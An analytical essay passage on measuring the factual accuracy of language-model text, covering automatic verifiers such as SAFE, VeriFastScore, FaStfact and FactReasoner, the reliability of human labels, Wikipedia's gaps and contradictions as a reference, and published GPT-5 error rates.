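A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so SAFE clearly beat the fact-checkers on disputed claims. The sample suggests that, across all the claims, SAFE was right and the fact-checkers wrong about 21% of the time, and the reverse about 5% of the time. SAFE's overall accuracy is still unknown, because both could be wrong on some of the claims where they agreed. If they were right every time they agreed, SAFE was right on 93% of the claims and the fact-checkers on 77%, which are the highest accuracies possible.

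The comparison was also uneven because the fact-checkers had to rely on English Wikipedia alone, while SAFE could search the web. If the final rulings also drew on the whole web, a fact-checker who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a claim could be marked wrong. Part of SAFE's advantage would then come from having more sources rather than from better judgment.

Wei and colleagues described the result as "superhuman". VentureBeat reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that this might mean only that SAFE was better than an underpaid crowd worker. That description is unfair to the experienced freelancers Min and colleagues had hired, but Marcus's main objection stands because the study didn't compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers who had the same access to the web. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*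 describes a test of fifteen models against professional fact-checkers. The models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They struggled, though choosing among six labels is harder than deciding whether a stated birthplace is correct.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared automatic verifiers with people who had the same access to evidence as SAFE. Three annotators with full use of the internet judged 786 claims from biographies, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They also tested their own verifier, BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and makes a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim.

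| Verifier | Agreement with the majority | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Searching the web clearly helped, but SAFE's five searches per claim seem wasteful. They often returned duplicates, and the researchers suspect that the extra results distracted the model. The agreement rates need context because GPT-4o's biographies in the same study had a factual precision of 90% to 95%, by BAFE's own count. On texts that accurate, a verifier that accepted every claim would agree with people about as often as BAFE did, so a measure of how well BAFE finds unsupported claims would be more informative.

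### Faster verifiers

Checking every claim separately is slow even without SAFE's repeated searches. VeriScore makes about 60 calls to models and the search engine for a typical answer, and takes 104 seconds on average. *VeriFastScore* makes fewer calls by searching once per sentence and pooling the results. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on VeriScore's outputs, then receives the answer with about 4,000 tokens of evidence and lists the claims and verdicts in a single call. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speedup, although VeriFastScore's average time of 23 seconds suggests a factor of about 4.5.

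VeriFastScore also matches VeriScore better in aggregate than on individual claims. Across twelve models, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.94, helped by a wide gap between the scores of open and commercial models. For single answers, the correlation was 0.80. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 18% with the opposite verdict, and missed 15%. The two methods therefore disagreed on roughly one in five of the claims they both found.

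These figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than accuracy, and VeriFastScore may have learned VeriScore's mistakes by training on its labels. The first author also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore had extracted from 21 answers. The answers contained all of these claims, and most of the verdicts were correct, but VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves time by not looking up every claim. A model extracts claims from several sentences at once and gives each a provisional verdict from memory. The verdict stands if it is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability. Otherwise, the system downloads whole web pages, and a verifier judges the claim from the most relevant parts. The system uses whole pages because search snippets often leave out the relevant passage. The method depends on the model's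 high-probability verdicts being reliable, and judging from memory had worked badly for ChatGPT in 2023.

On 400 answers that people had annotated, the average F1@K (in a slightly modified form) was 0.792 according to the human labels and 0.780 according to FaStfact. VeriScore gave 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with SAFE's 49,600. The gap of 0.012 looks excellent until the results are broken down by source:

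| Source of the prompts | Human labels | FaStfact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 |
| FactcheckBench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 |
| FActScore biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | **+0.155** |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 | **−0.115** |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 |
| All | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 |

FaStfact scored biographies much too high and everything else too low, so the errors nearly cancelled in the overall score. The comparison with other methods may also favour FaStfact. The annotators seem to have edited its list of claims instead of writing their own, since Wan and colleagues report how many claims the annotators removed, added, revised and left unchanged.

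### How reliable are the human labels?

Tests of verifiers usually treat human labels as correct. People agree fairly well on simple claims when they are given the evidence. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 claims against the same search results, and all three agreed on 82%. But a verifier's apparent accuracy depends on whose labels it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators had labelled different samples, which may account for some of the gap. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

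Published test sets also contain clear labeling mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that 6.7% of 1,749 test items had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. The researchers looked for such items only where at least one model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any mistake that all the models shared with the annotators. *Verify with Caution* (2025) lists inaccurate human labels as a possible source of error in its own results. If 8% of labels are wrong, a perfect verifier would score 92%, and a verifier that reproduced the annotators' mistakes would score higher.

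Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against treating expert labels as the truth in *DeepFact*. They studied deep research reports, which are long reviews of the scientific literature written by AI systems that search the web. A single claim in such a report can take hours to check. They recruited PhD-level specialists, gave them reports on questions from their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

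The 39% error rate can't be applied to ordinary claims, because Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, which means they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. The experiment therefore mostly measures how easily a careful reader overlooks a subtle error in a long technical report, and it is weak evidence about labels for biographies. It still shows that a single expert's label is not a safe standard for such reports.

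The specialists did much better when they had an argument to assess. In three further rounds, an AI verifier challenged the existing labels and presented its evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept each change. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%, as the verifiers improved. They didn't simply defer to the AI. In the first of these rounds, they replaced their own mistake with the AI's correct verdict on 22.4% of the claims, kept a correct label despite a wrong verdict on 13.3%, and gave up a correct label for a wrong one on only 2.8%. Some of the later gains may come from seeing the same material repeatedly.

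Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test verifiers on 621 claims, about 59% of which were supported. A verifier that accepted every claim would therefore have been about 59% accurate. Using GPT-4.1, SAFE was 55.9% accurate and VeriScore 52.5%. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported claims, because search snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. It would have reported a factual precision of about 31%, roughly half the true value. On FaStfact's general questions, however, SAFE's scores were too high.

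Their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves and summarises documents, then asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or exhausts its budget. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 a claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 a claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval, however, because versions of it had proposed many of the label changes that the specialists accepted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can adapt a test set to the verifiers that challenge it, and plan expert checks to correct this.

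They also re-examined cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in older test sets. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Like the re-judging of SAFE's disagreements, this procedure can only raise the verifier's estimated accuracy, because it never checks labels that are wrong in the same way as the verifier. Re-judging a random sample of the agreements as well would remove this bias.

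Replacing human labels with a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, at first labelled 52 real papers as fake, and an audit later corrected the labels. Three models from different companies then judged these papers and 80 invented citations without seeing the labels. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the invented citations but only 32.7% of the real papers, so it would have repeated most of the original mistakes.

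## What one reference can and cannot settle

Even a verifier that never misread its evidence would show only whether the reference supports a claim. Most people who read a factuality score want to know whether the claims are true, and they infer that a claim is false if Wikipedia doesn't support it.

Suppose a verifier finds no support on Greta Gerwig's Wikipedia page for the claim that she studied at the San Francisco Art Institute. We can conclude that the claim is false only if the page is about the right person, is current, is correct about her education, is consistent with itself and with other pages, and is complete enough that it would have mentioned the school if she had gone there. Concluding that a supported claim is true requires all of these except completeness.

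### Support relative to a trusted source

Min and colleagues ask only whether a source that users trust supports a claim, so they don't need to infer anything further from a lack of support in Wikipedia. This makes the score reproducible, since two people with the same copy of Wikipedia can settle most disputes by checking it. The approach also suits many uses. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to stick to the product manuals cares mainly about whether the manuals support an answer, and little about truth beyond them.

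But if we accept the reply, we can't call unsupported claims errors, and Min and colleagues don't quite keep to that. Their introduction describes commercial models as "riddled with errors" on the strength of FActScores between 42% and 71%. We also can't compare scores across references, because 60% against Wikipedia and 75% against Google results measure different things. Nor can we find that a model is right and the reference wrong. Min and colleagues remark that PerplexityAI should get a perfect score if it simply copies the right Wikipedia page. Under their definition, that would be true even if the page were full of mistakes.

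The reply also doesn't cover every assumption. A user who accepts a source as it stands accepts its gaps, mistakes and age. But if one Wikipedia page supports a claim and another contradicts it, there is no definite answer to whether Wikipedia supports the claim. The definition therefore still needs its third assumption, that pieces of information in the reference don't conflict or overlap.

### Claims that the page leaves out

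To test Wikipedia's completeness, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare people and checked them against the whole web. Three had support elsewhere. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, *Cut*, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia didn't mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage of people is high.

Three in 30 is 10%, but a sample this small gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. The check also finds only true claims that somebody has documented online, so the other 27 weren't necessarily false. Everyone in the study had a Wikipedia page, which leaves out the people about whom Wikipedia is least complete.

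A second check, on 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, shows more clearly what "unsupported" covers. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For example, PerplexityAI gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, and the page gave 2020. No sentence contradicted another seven, but the researchers inferred that they were wrong because Wikipedia didn't mention them. Five claims were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency in Wikipedia.

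The seven omissions aren't all equally good evidence. One claim was that Julia Faye's notable films include *Cleopatra* (1934), and neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities. A page on a film actress would very probably list a notable film, whereas pages on actors often leave out their donations. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks, and $m$ the probability that the page would mention it if it were true. If the page never contains the claim when it is false, then

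$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid\text{not mentioned}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the page is checked. If the page would mention the claim 95% of the time when true, its omission lowers that chance to 5%. If the page would mention it only 20% of the time, its omission lowers the chance only to 44%. FActScore treats both omissions as full failures.

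The annotators' mistakes point to another gap, which is that a fact missing from the subject's own page may appear elsewhere in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's page on *Românul* names Zamfir Arbore as a staff member, but his own page doesn't mention this, and the annotator marked the claim as unsupported. The automatic verifier is bound to make the same mistake because it searches only the subject's page, so a claim labeled "not supported by Wikipedia" is often just missing from that page.

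### The choice of Wikipedia edition

How much that article contains depends on its language. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) took 157 people whose biographies Min's fact-checkers had labelled, and replaced the English Wikipedia article on each with a machine translation of the article from another edition. They measured the error as the difference between the resulting FActScores and the human ones. It was close to zero with the English articles, somewhat larger with the French, Spanish and German ones, and larger still with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. The error fell roughly linearly with article length.

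Translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Shafayat and colleagues translated the labelled biographies into eight other languages and back into English, the average error stayed within about four percentage points. Length and coverage matter more. Pooling the articles from several European editions brought the error close to zero, as did pooling every edition except English. Pooling the Asian editions left an error of about 20 percentage points.

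The human labels in this experiment came from English Wikipedia, so the English edition was bound to come out best. If a Korean article confirmed a true claim that the English article lacked, that counted against the Korean article. The results therefore measure how well each edition can stand in for the English one, not how close it is to the truth.

The same worry applies to comparisons between regions. Shafayat and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more accurately about national leaders from North America and Europe than about leaders from elsewhere, in every language they tested. Some of this difference is probably real. But they checked the text against English Wikipedia, which has no articles on many local politicians. If its articles on national leaders from other regions are thinner, the reference accounts for part of the gap.

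One way to separate the two is to score the encyclopaedia itself. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) does this in one step, translating the Wikipedia summaries of 485 notable people from other languages into English and computing their FActScores against English Wikipedia. A summary with no mistakes will still score below 100% if it contains true details that the English article omits. That shortfall is a baseline and shouldn't be counted against a model writing in the same language.

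### How far the score can be from the truth

The effect of gaps and mistakes in a reference is easy to work out if the verifier reads the reference perfectly. Let $P$ be the measured precision, and suppose that a share $r$ of the supported claims are false, because the reference is wrong. The supported claims that are true then make up $P(1-r)$ of the total. Suppose also that a share $q$ of the unsupported claims are true, because the reference is incomplete or wrong. They add $(1-P)q$. The true precision $T$ is the sum:

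$$T = P(1-r) + (1-P)\,q$$

The table uses two values of $P$, 16% and 99%. ChatGPT scored 16% on the rarest people in the 2023 study, and 99% corresponds to the error rates near 1% that some developers now report. The value of $q$, 0.1, comes from the coverage check, and the values of $r$ are only illustrations.

| Measured precision | True precision if r = 0 | if r = 1% | if r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
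| 16% | 24.4% | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |

At a measured precision of 16%, correcting for gaps in the reference raises the estimate of true precision by about eight points, while correcting for mistakes in the reference hardly changes it. The estimate depends heavily on $q$, whose interval of 2% to 27% puts the true precision anywhere from 18% to 38%.

At 99%, errors in the reference matter more than gaps. The gaps add a tenth of a point to the measured error rate, while an $r$ of 1% makes the true error rate 1.9%, nearly double the measured 1%. If $r$ is 3%, the true error rate is 3.9%, and the reference supports about three quarters of the false claims, so no improvement to the verifier would find them.

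The two effects cancel when $r = q(1-P)/P$. For the score to overstate the model's accuracy, more than half of the supported claims would have to be false at a measured precision of 16%, but only one in a thousand at 99%.

The value of 0.1 for $q$ needs a fresh check before it is applied to current models, because it comes from a 2023 model that invented a great deal about obscure people. When a model rarely invents anything, a larger share of its few unsupported claims may be true but missing from the reference. But at a measured precision of 99%, even a $q$ of 1 could add only one percentage point, whereas the effect of $r$ has no such limit.

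### Mistakes and contradictions in Wikipedia

The size of $r$ is therefore the important unknown for accurate models, and published figures on Wikipedia's mistakes give it only indirectly. The best-known figures are from 2005, when the journal *Nature* had specialists review matching entries in Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found an average of about four inaccuracies per Wikipedia entry and three per *Britannica* entry. Britannica disputed the method. The counts are also per entry rather than per claim, and Wikipedia has changed a great deal since.

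More recently, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, they drew 700 atomic facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search Wikipedia repeatedly for passages that contradict a given fact. It flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions, but the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, so sampling error alone would allow a rate half as high.

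When two statements conflict, at least one is usually wrong, but the sampled fact may be the right one. If exactly one statement in each pair is wrong, and the sampled fact is equally likely to be either, then finding contradictions for 3.3% of facts implies that about 1.6% of facts are wrong. The true figure could be lower because some conflicts come from different definitions, or higher because a mistake can't show up as a contradiction if no other page covers the subject. The claims in a chatbot's answers also aren't a random sample of Wikipedia's facts, and probably lean towards well-known ones, which many editors have checked. This evidence makes an $r$ of around 1% plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

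Semnani and colleagues collected 331 contradictions from Wikipedia's more important articles and found that 55% were numerical. In 23% of the total, the numbers differed by a single unit, often one year. Such contradictions are worrying for anyone who scores biographies. In a typical numerical contradiction, the page on Oscar Niemeyer gives the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own page gives his birth date as February 1902, which makes him 34. A verifier with only the Niemeyer page would accept the wrong age.

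Contradictions also get into the datasets that researchers use to train and compare verifiers. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia's text and tables, Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported have contrary evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia. One such claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table dates the creation of the title to 1492, so an annotator who started from the table could have marked the claim as refuted.

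Min and colleagues also found this problem, on a small scale. The Wikipedia page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer said in the text that he became ambassador to the Holy See in 2009, but a table gave 2008, so two fact-checkers chose different labels. In another case, PerplexityAI repeated a Wikipedia sentence saying that a film had won several awards for its first-time director, but a table listed only one. The fact-checkers marked the claim as unsupported because they had found the table, and would have marked it as supported if they had read only the sentence.

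*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether a language model can notice such conflicts when it acts as the verifier. The researchers checked 261 warning tags that Wikipedia editors had attached to contradictory passages, found 130 valid, and wrote 253 test questions whose answers depend on which of two passages one reads. For instance, according to one passage three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and according to another only two do.

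On a sample of 48 questions, five models received both passages, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it reported the conflict without taking sides. The best model, Llama 3 70B, did this 10% of the time. When prompted to watch for contradictions, it reached 44%, but the gain came mostly from conflicts visible on the surface. It got 60% of those right and only 18% of the ones that take some reasoning, such as a count of survivors from the *Lusitania* that disagrees with the numbers aboard and lost. Most of the answers gave only one side or favoured it. These models are two years old and newer ones may well do better, but a verifier that fails in this way gives a confident verdict, and its score doesn't show that the passages conflict.

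### When the model has studied the reference

If a model's mistakes were unrelated to Wikipedia's, $r$ would be tiny, since a model that invents a birth year will seldom choose the same wrong year as a careless editor. But developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, and Hou and colleagues point out that the training copies usually lack the editors' warning tags, so a model learns disputed sentences in the same way as sound ones.

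They also asked their five models the questions without any passages. Between 38% and 60% of the answers matched at least one of the two conflicting Wikipedia answers, which they take as a sign that the models' knowledge overlaps heavily with Wikipedia. The figures overstate the overlap, because many of the questions are yes-or-no questions, and either answer will match one side whatever the model has learned.

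The overlap matters most when models are close to perfect. Suppose two models each make one statement on each of the same 100 points, and Wikipedia is wrong on two of them. The first model has memorized Wikipedia and repeats both mistakes, so it scores 100% when its true precision is 98%. The second has learned the right answers from better sources, so it scores 98% and ranks lower, even though its true precision is 100%. In the formula, $r$ is 2% for the first model and zero for the second, and $q$ is 100% for the second. Both depend on the model as well as the reference, so an evaluator can't measure them once and apply them to every model.

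### Dated copies

Researchers usually work from a frozen copy of Wikipedia, such as the April 2023 copy that FActScore's verifier uses. A frozen copy lets others repeat the measurement, which is why Semnani and colleagues also used one, but it goes out of date. It lacks support for true claims about later events, which raises $q$, and it still supports claims that have stopped being true, which raises $r$. For example, the United States had no official language in April 2023 but has had one since March 2025, so a verifier with the 2023 copy would probably accept the claim that the country has none and reject the claim that it has one.

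Splitting text into atomic claims makes this worse because the decomposer often drops the date. Semnani and colleagues found that CLAIRE sometimes reported a contradiction between two facts that were true at different times, because neither included a year.

The right date for the reference copy depends on the question. To measure how faithfully a model reports what it could have learned, an evaluator should use a copy from about the end of the model's training data. If the question is whether a reader can rely on the answer today, the copy should be as recent as possible, although the model will then lose points for facts that changed after its training. Evaluators should at least give the date, because a model that scored 60% against a 2023 copy and 57% against a 2026 copy may not have changed.

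### People who share a name

A claim can be supported by a page about the wrong person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of a short biography of Dick Hanley, in which a Llama model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has two people of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in 1970. The biography describes no real person, but its FActScore is 100% by definition because every claim in it is true of one Hanley or the other.

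Their alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong to the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. For each group $\mathcal{A}_{y,i}$, the method finds the real person who fits the claims best, and then checks the whole group against that person's page, $\mathcal{C}_i^*$:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{y,i}}\mathbb{I}\big[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}_i^*\big]$$

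Suppose a biography makes ten claims, six true only of the swimmer and four true only of the coach. If it reads like the life of one man, all ten claims form a single group, the swimmer fits best, and the score is 60%. If it makes clear that there were two Hanleys, the claims form two groups and the score is 100%. The first version scores lower because it misleads the reader into thinking the two are one man.

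Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average, and had models write biographies from five retrieved passages. One answer about John Hemming mixed three people and scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. In the human evaluation, the open models Llama-13B and Tulu scored 8% to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. ChatGPT kept the people apart much better. The size of the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of how large it would be on ordinary prompts, because every name in the test was ambiguous and the retrieval step often supplied pages about several people.

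The automatic version of FActScore is less prone to this failure than FActScore as defined, because it searches only one page. It would reject the claim about the coach's death if it had the swimmer's page. But searching only one page would also make it miss Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*, as the human annotator did, and it can't work if the evaluator picks the wrong page. For example, the gun designer John Browning had a half-brother called Jonathan, born in 1859, but the Jonathan Browning who has his own page is a gunsmith born in 1805. A verifier with that page would reject a correct birth year for the half-brother. Semnani and colleagues report that all the systems they tested often confused people with the same name, and flagged contradictions that weren't there.

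### Adding more sources

One remedy for an incomplete reference is a larger one. Marinescu and colleagues had a Llama model answer 200 questions from a Reddit history forum, then checked the same claims against Wikipedia and against Google results. With one version of their verifier, Wikipedia supported 45% of the claims and the web supported 76%. Of the 22 or so claims in an average answer, each source contradicted about one, but Wikipedia left ten undecided and the web left three. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from claims that the Wikipedia passages could not settle. For questions like these, it would be badly wrong to treat every claim that Wikipedia doesn't support as false.

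These answers had no human labels, so some of the added support may be spurious. The verifier also received up to five web pages for each claim but only three from Wikipedia, which gives the web an advantage unrelated to its breadth.

Adding sources covers more true claims but can also let in more mistakes. If support from one source is enough, each added source is another chance to accept a false claim. For example, if each of five independent sources has a 1% chance of containing a particular false claim, the chance that at least one contains it is 4.9%. An evaluator could require two sources to agree, but that would reject true claims that only one source records. Two matching pages may also amount to one source, because websites copy from Wikipedia and from each other. Another drawback of open search, which SAFE uses, is that its results change from month to month.

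A larger reference therefore suits a model with many unsupported claims, where $q$ matters most. For a model near 99%, a larger reference could make the score less accurate, unless the added sources are more reliable than the first.

### Weighing passages against each other

FactReasoner, the verifier that Marinescu and colleagues built, is designed to do without the assumption that the reference never conflicts with itself. It splits the answer and retrieves several passages for each claim in the usual way, but instead of asking a model for a verdict, it calculates a probability:

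1. Each claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and each passage with 99%. An evaluator can give passages from a less reliable source a lower starting value.
2. A language model decides whether a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and the probability it assigns to that judgment sets the strength of the link.
3. A standard algorithm combines all the links and works out how probable each claim is. A claim counts as supported if it ends above 50%.

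The paper's worked example has one claim and two Wikipedia passages. The first passage entails the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the second contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. The claim starts at odds of 1 to 1. Under the paper's formulas, the first passage multiplies the odds by about 3.9 and the second multiplies them by 0.12. This gives odds of 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32%, so the claim fails. If a third passage has no bearing on the claim but contradicts the second passage, the second becomes less credible, the claim's probability rises to 59%, and the claim passes.

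To test the method, they used the 157 ChatGPT biographies that Min's fact-checkers had labelled. These had 31 claims on average, and people found support for 20 of them, or 62%. The table gives average results with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and Wikipedia as the reference. The last column is the average gap between a method's score for a biography and the human score.

| Method | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Precision | Average gap |
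|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 19 | 12 (all unsupported) | – | 59% | 16 points |
| VeriScore's prompt | 12 | 0 | 18 | 38% | 27 points |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 13 | 1 | 16 | 42% | 23 points |
| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 19 | 2 | 9 | 60% | **11 points** |
| The same, with links between passages | 19 | 2 | 9 | 60% | **11 points** |

The fuller versions of FactReasoner came closest to the human scores. The version in the last row, which weighs passages against each other, did no better than the one above it. Marinescu and colleagues explain that most of the links between passages were equivalences, so there was little conflict to resolve. The improvement came from comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the whole biography, instead of just its own three. The other methods weren't given those extra passages, and when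 FactReasoner was limited to the same three, it did worse than FActScore's prompt. The results are therefore good evidence for sharing passages between claims, but hardly any evidence of how well the method handles contradictions, which a set such as WikiContradict would test better.

Reading more passages has its own risk. When a smaller, older model judged the links, comparing each claim with all the passages instead of only its own raised the number of supposed contradictions from 5 to 16 per biography, and the average gap from 25 points to 34. It also requires many more judgments. With 31 claims and three different passages for each, FActScore's prompt needs 31 judgments, while comparing every claim with every passage takes nearly 2,900. Linking the passages to each other can add more than 8,000.

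Overlap in the reference, the other half of the third assumption, is still a problem. By the paper's formulas, one supporting passage with a strength of 0.8 raises a claim's probability of being true to about 80%, and two raise it to 94%. FactReasoner removes exact duplicates, but if one page paraphrases another, the same information counts twice. Marking the two passages as equivalent doesn't prevent this, since each still multiplies the odds. FactReasoner can settle conflicts between the passages it retrieves, but if Wikipedia is wrong and no retrieved passage contradicts it, the false claim still gets a high probability.

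The paper also proposes measuring how well the evidence settles a text by averaging $-p\log p$ over its claims, where $p$ is a claim's probability. It treats values near zero as a sign of a truthful answer. But $-p\log p$ approaches zero as $p$ approaches either zero or one, so a text that is certainly false would get the same value as one that is certainly true. The paper mistakenly gives the false text a value of infinity.

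### A third label

FactReasoner, VeriScore and several other methods separate contradicted claims from undecided ones. This clearly improves on FActScore's single "unsupported" label because it lets an evaluator report a range. In the fuller FactReasoner results, precision is about 60% if every undecided claim is false and about 90% if every one is true. A range that wide is less convenient than one number, but it more accurately reflects what the passages establish.

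A claim can be labelled "undecided" because the reference has a gap, the search failed or the verifier was too cautious, and only the first of these is a fact about the reference. With VeriScore's prompt, the model found support for 12 claims in the average biography and left 18 undecided, while people who also used Wikipedia found support for 20. At least eight of the undecided claims therefore had support in Wikipedia that the search missed or the model judged too strictly. People also agree less often when they have to tell a contradiction from missing evidence, so the "undecided" label makes the verdicts more informative but less repeatable.

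A third label also doesn't help estimate $r$, because it divides up only the claims that lack support. To estimate $r$, someone has to check a sample of supported claims against better sources than the reference, such as birth records, a film's credits or the original paper. This is slow when mistakes are rare. If a checker finds no false claims among 300 supported ones, we can be 95% confident that $r$ is below 1%. But if $q$ is 10%, a measured 99% overstates the model's accuracy once $r$ exceeds about 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that $r$ is below 0.1%, the checker would need to find no false claims among about 3,000.

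## Published factuality scores of current models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives error rates near 1%. For one test, the company used questions about concepts and objects from LongFact and requests for biographies from FActScore. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Separate runs of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the whole answer, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

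The table gives the share of claims with errors. The first figure in each cell is for models that could search the web while answering, and the second is for models that couldn't.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% / 1.1% | 0.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% / 0.9% | 0.8% / 1.8% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 1.9% / 3.1% | 2.1% / 7.8% |
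| o3 | 4.5% / 5.9% | 5.1% / 7.9% | 5.7% / 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% / 2.3% | 4.1% / 9.6% | 5.1% / 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | – / 0.8% | – / 1.3% | – / 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | – / 0.9% | – / 1.1% | – / 5.6% |

OpenAI found errors in 0.7% to 1.0% of the claims that gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of its family, made with browsing, and in 4.5% to 5.7% of those o3 made with browsing. OpenAI says gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3, and this holds in all six comparisons.

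But o3 is a weak baseline. With browsing off, OpenAI measured slightly lower error rates for the older GPT-4o than for gpt-5-thinking on both sets of LongFact questions. On biographies, the error rate was 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, 5.6% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for o3. Perhaps o3 attempted more claims, or more specific ones, but we can't tell from the charts because they give only error rates.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

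OpenAI also tested its models, with browsing, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor errors, and OpenAI reported the results in two units:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
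| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These error rates are much higher than those on the public prompts. GPT-4o got about 1% of its claims wrong on LongFact without browsing, and 12.9% wrong in ordinary conversations. The graders differed too, but a low error rate on encyclopaedic questions is a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use.

The first column estimates how likely a single claim is to be wrong, and the second how likely an answer is to contain a serious mistake. Having several claims per answer raises the second rate, while leaving out minor errors lowers it. If every claim is either correct or wrong, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer. About one answer in three would then contain a wrong claim if no answer had more than one, and 29% would contain at least one if errors were independent. OpenAI found major errors in only 4.8% of answers, so most of the errors were minor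 or were concentrated in a few answers. The two rates, 4.5% and 4.8%, are close only by coincidence. For o3, assuming independent errors gives 70% of answers with some error, compared with 22.0% with a major one.

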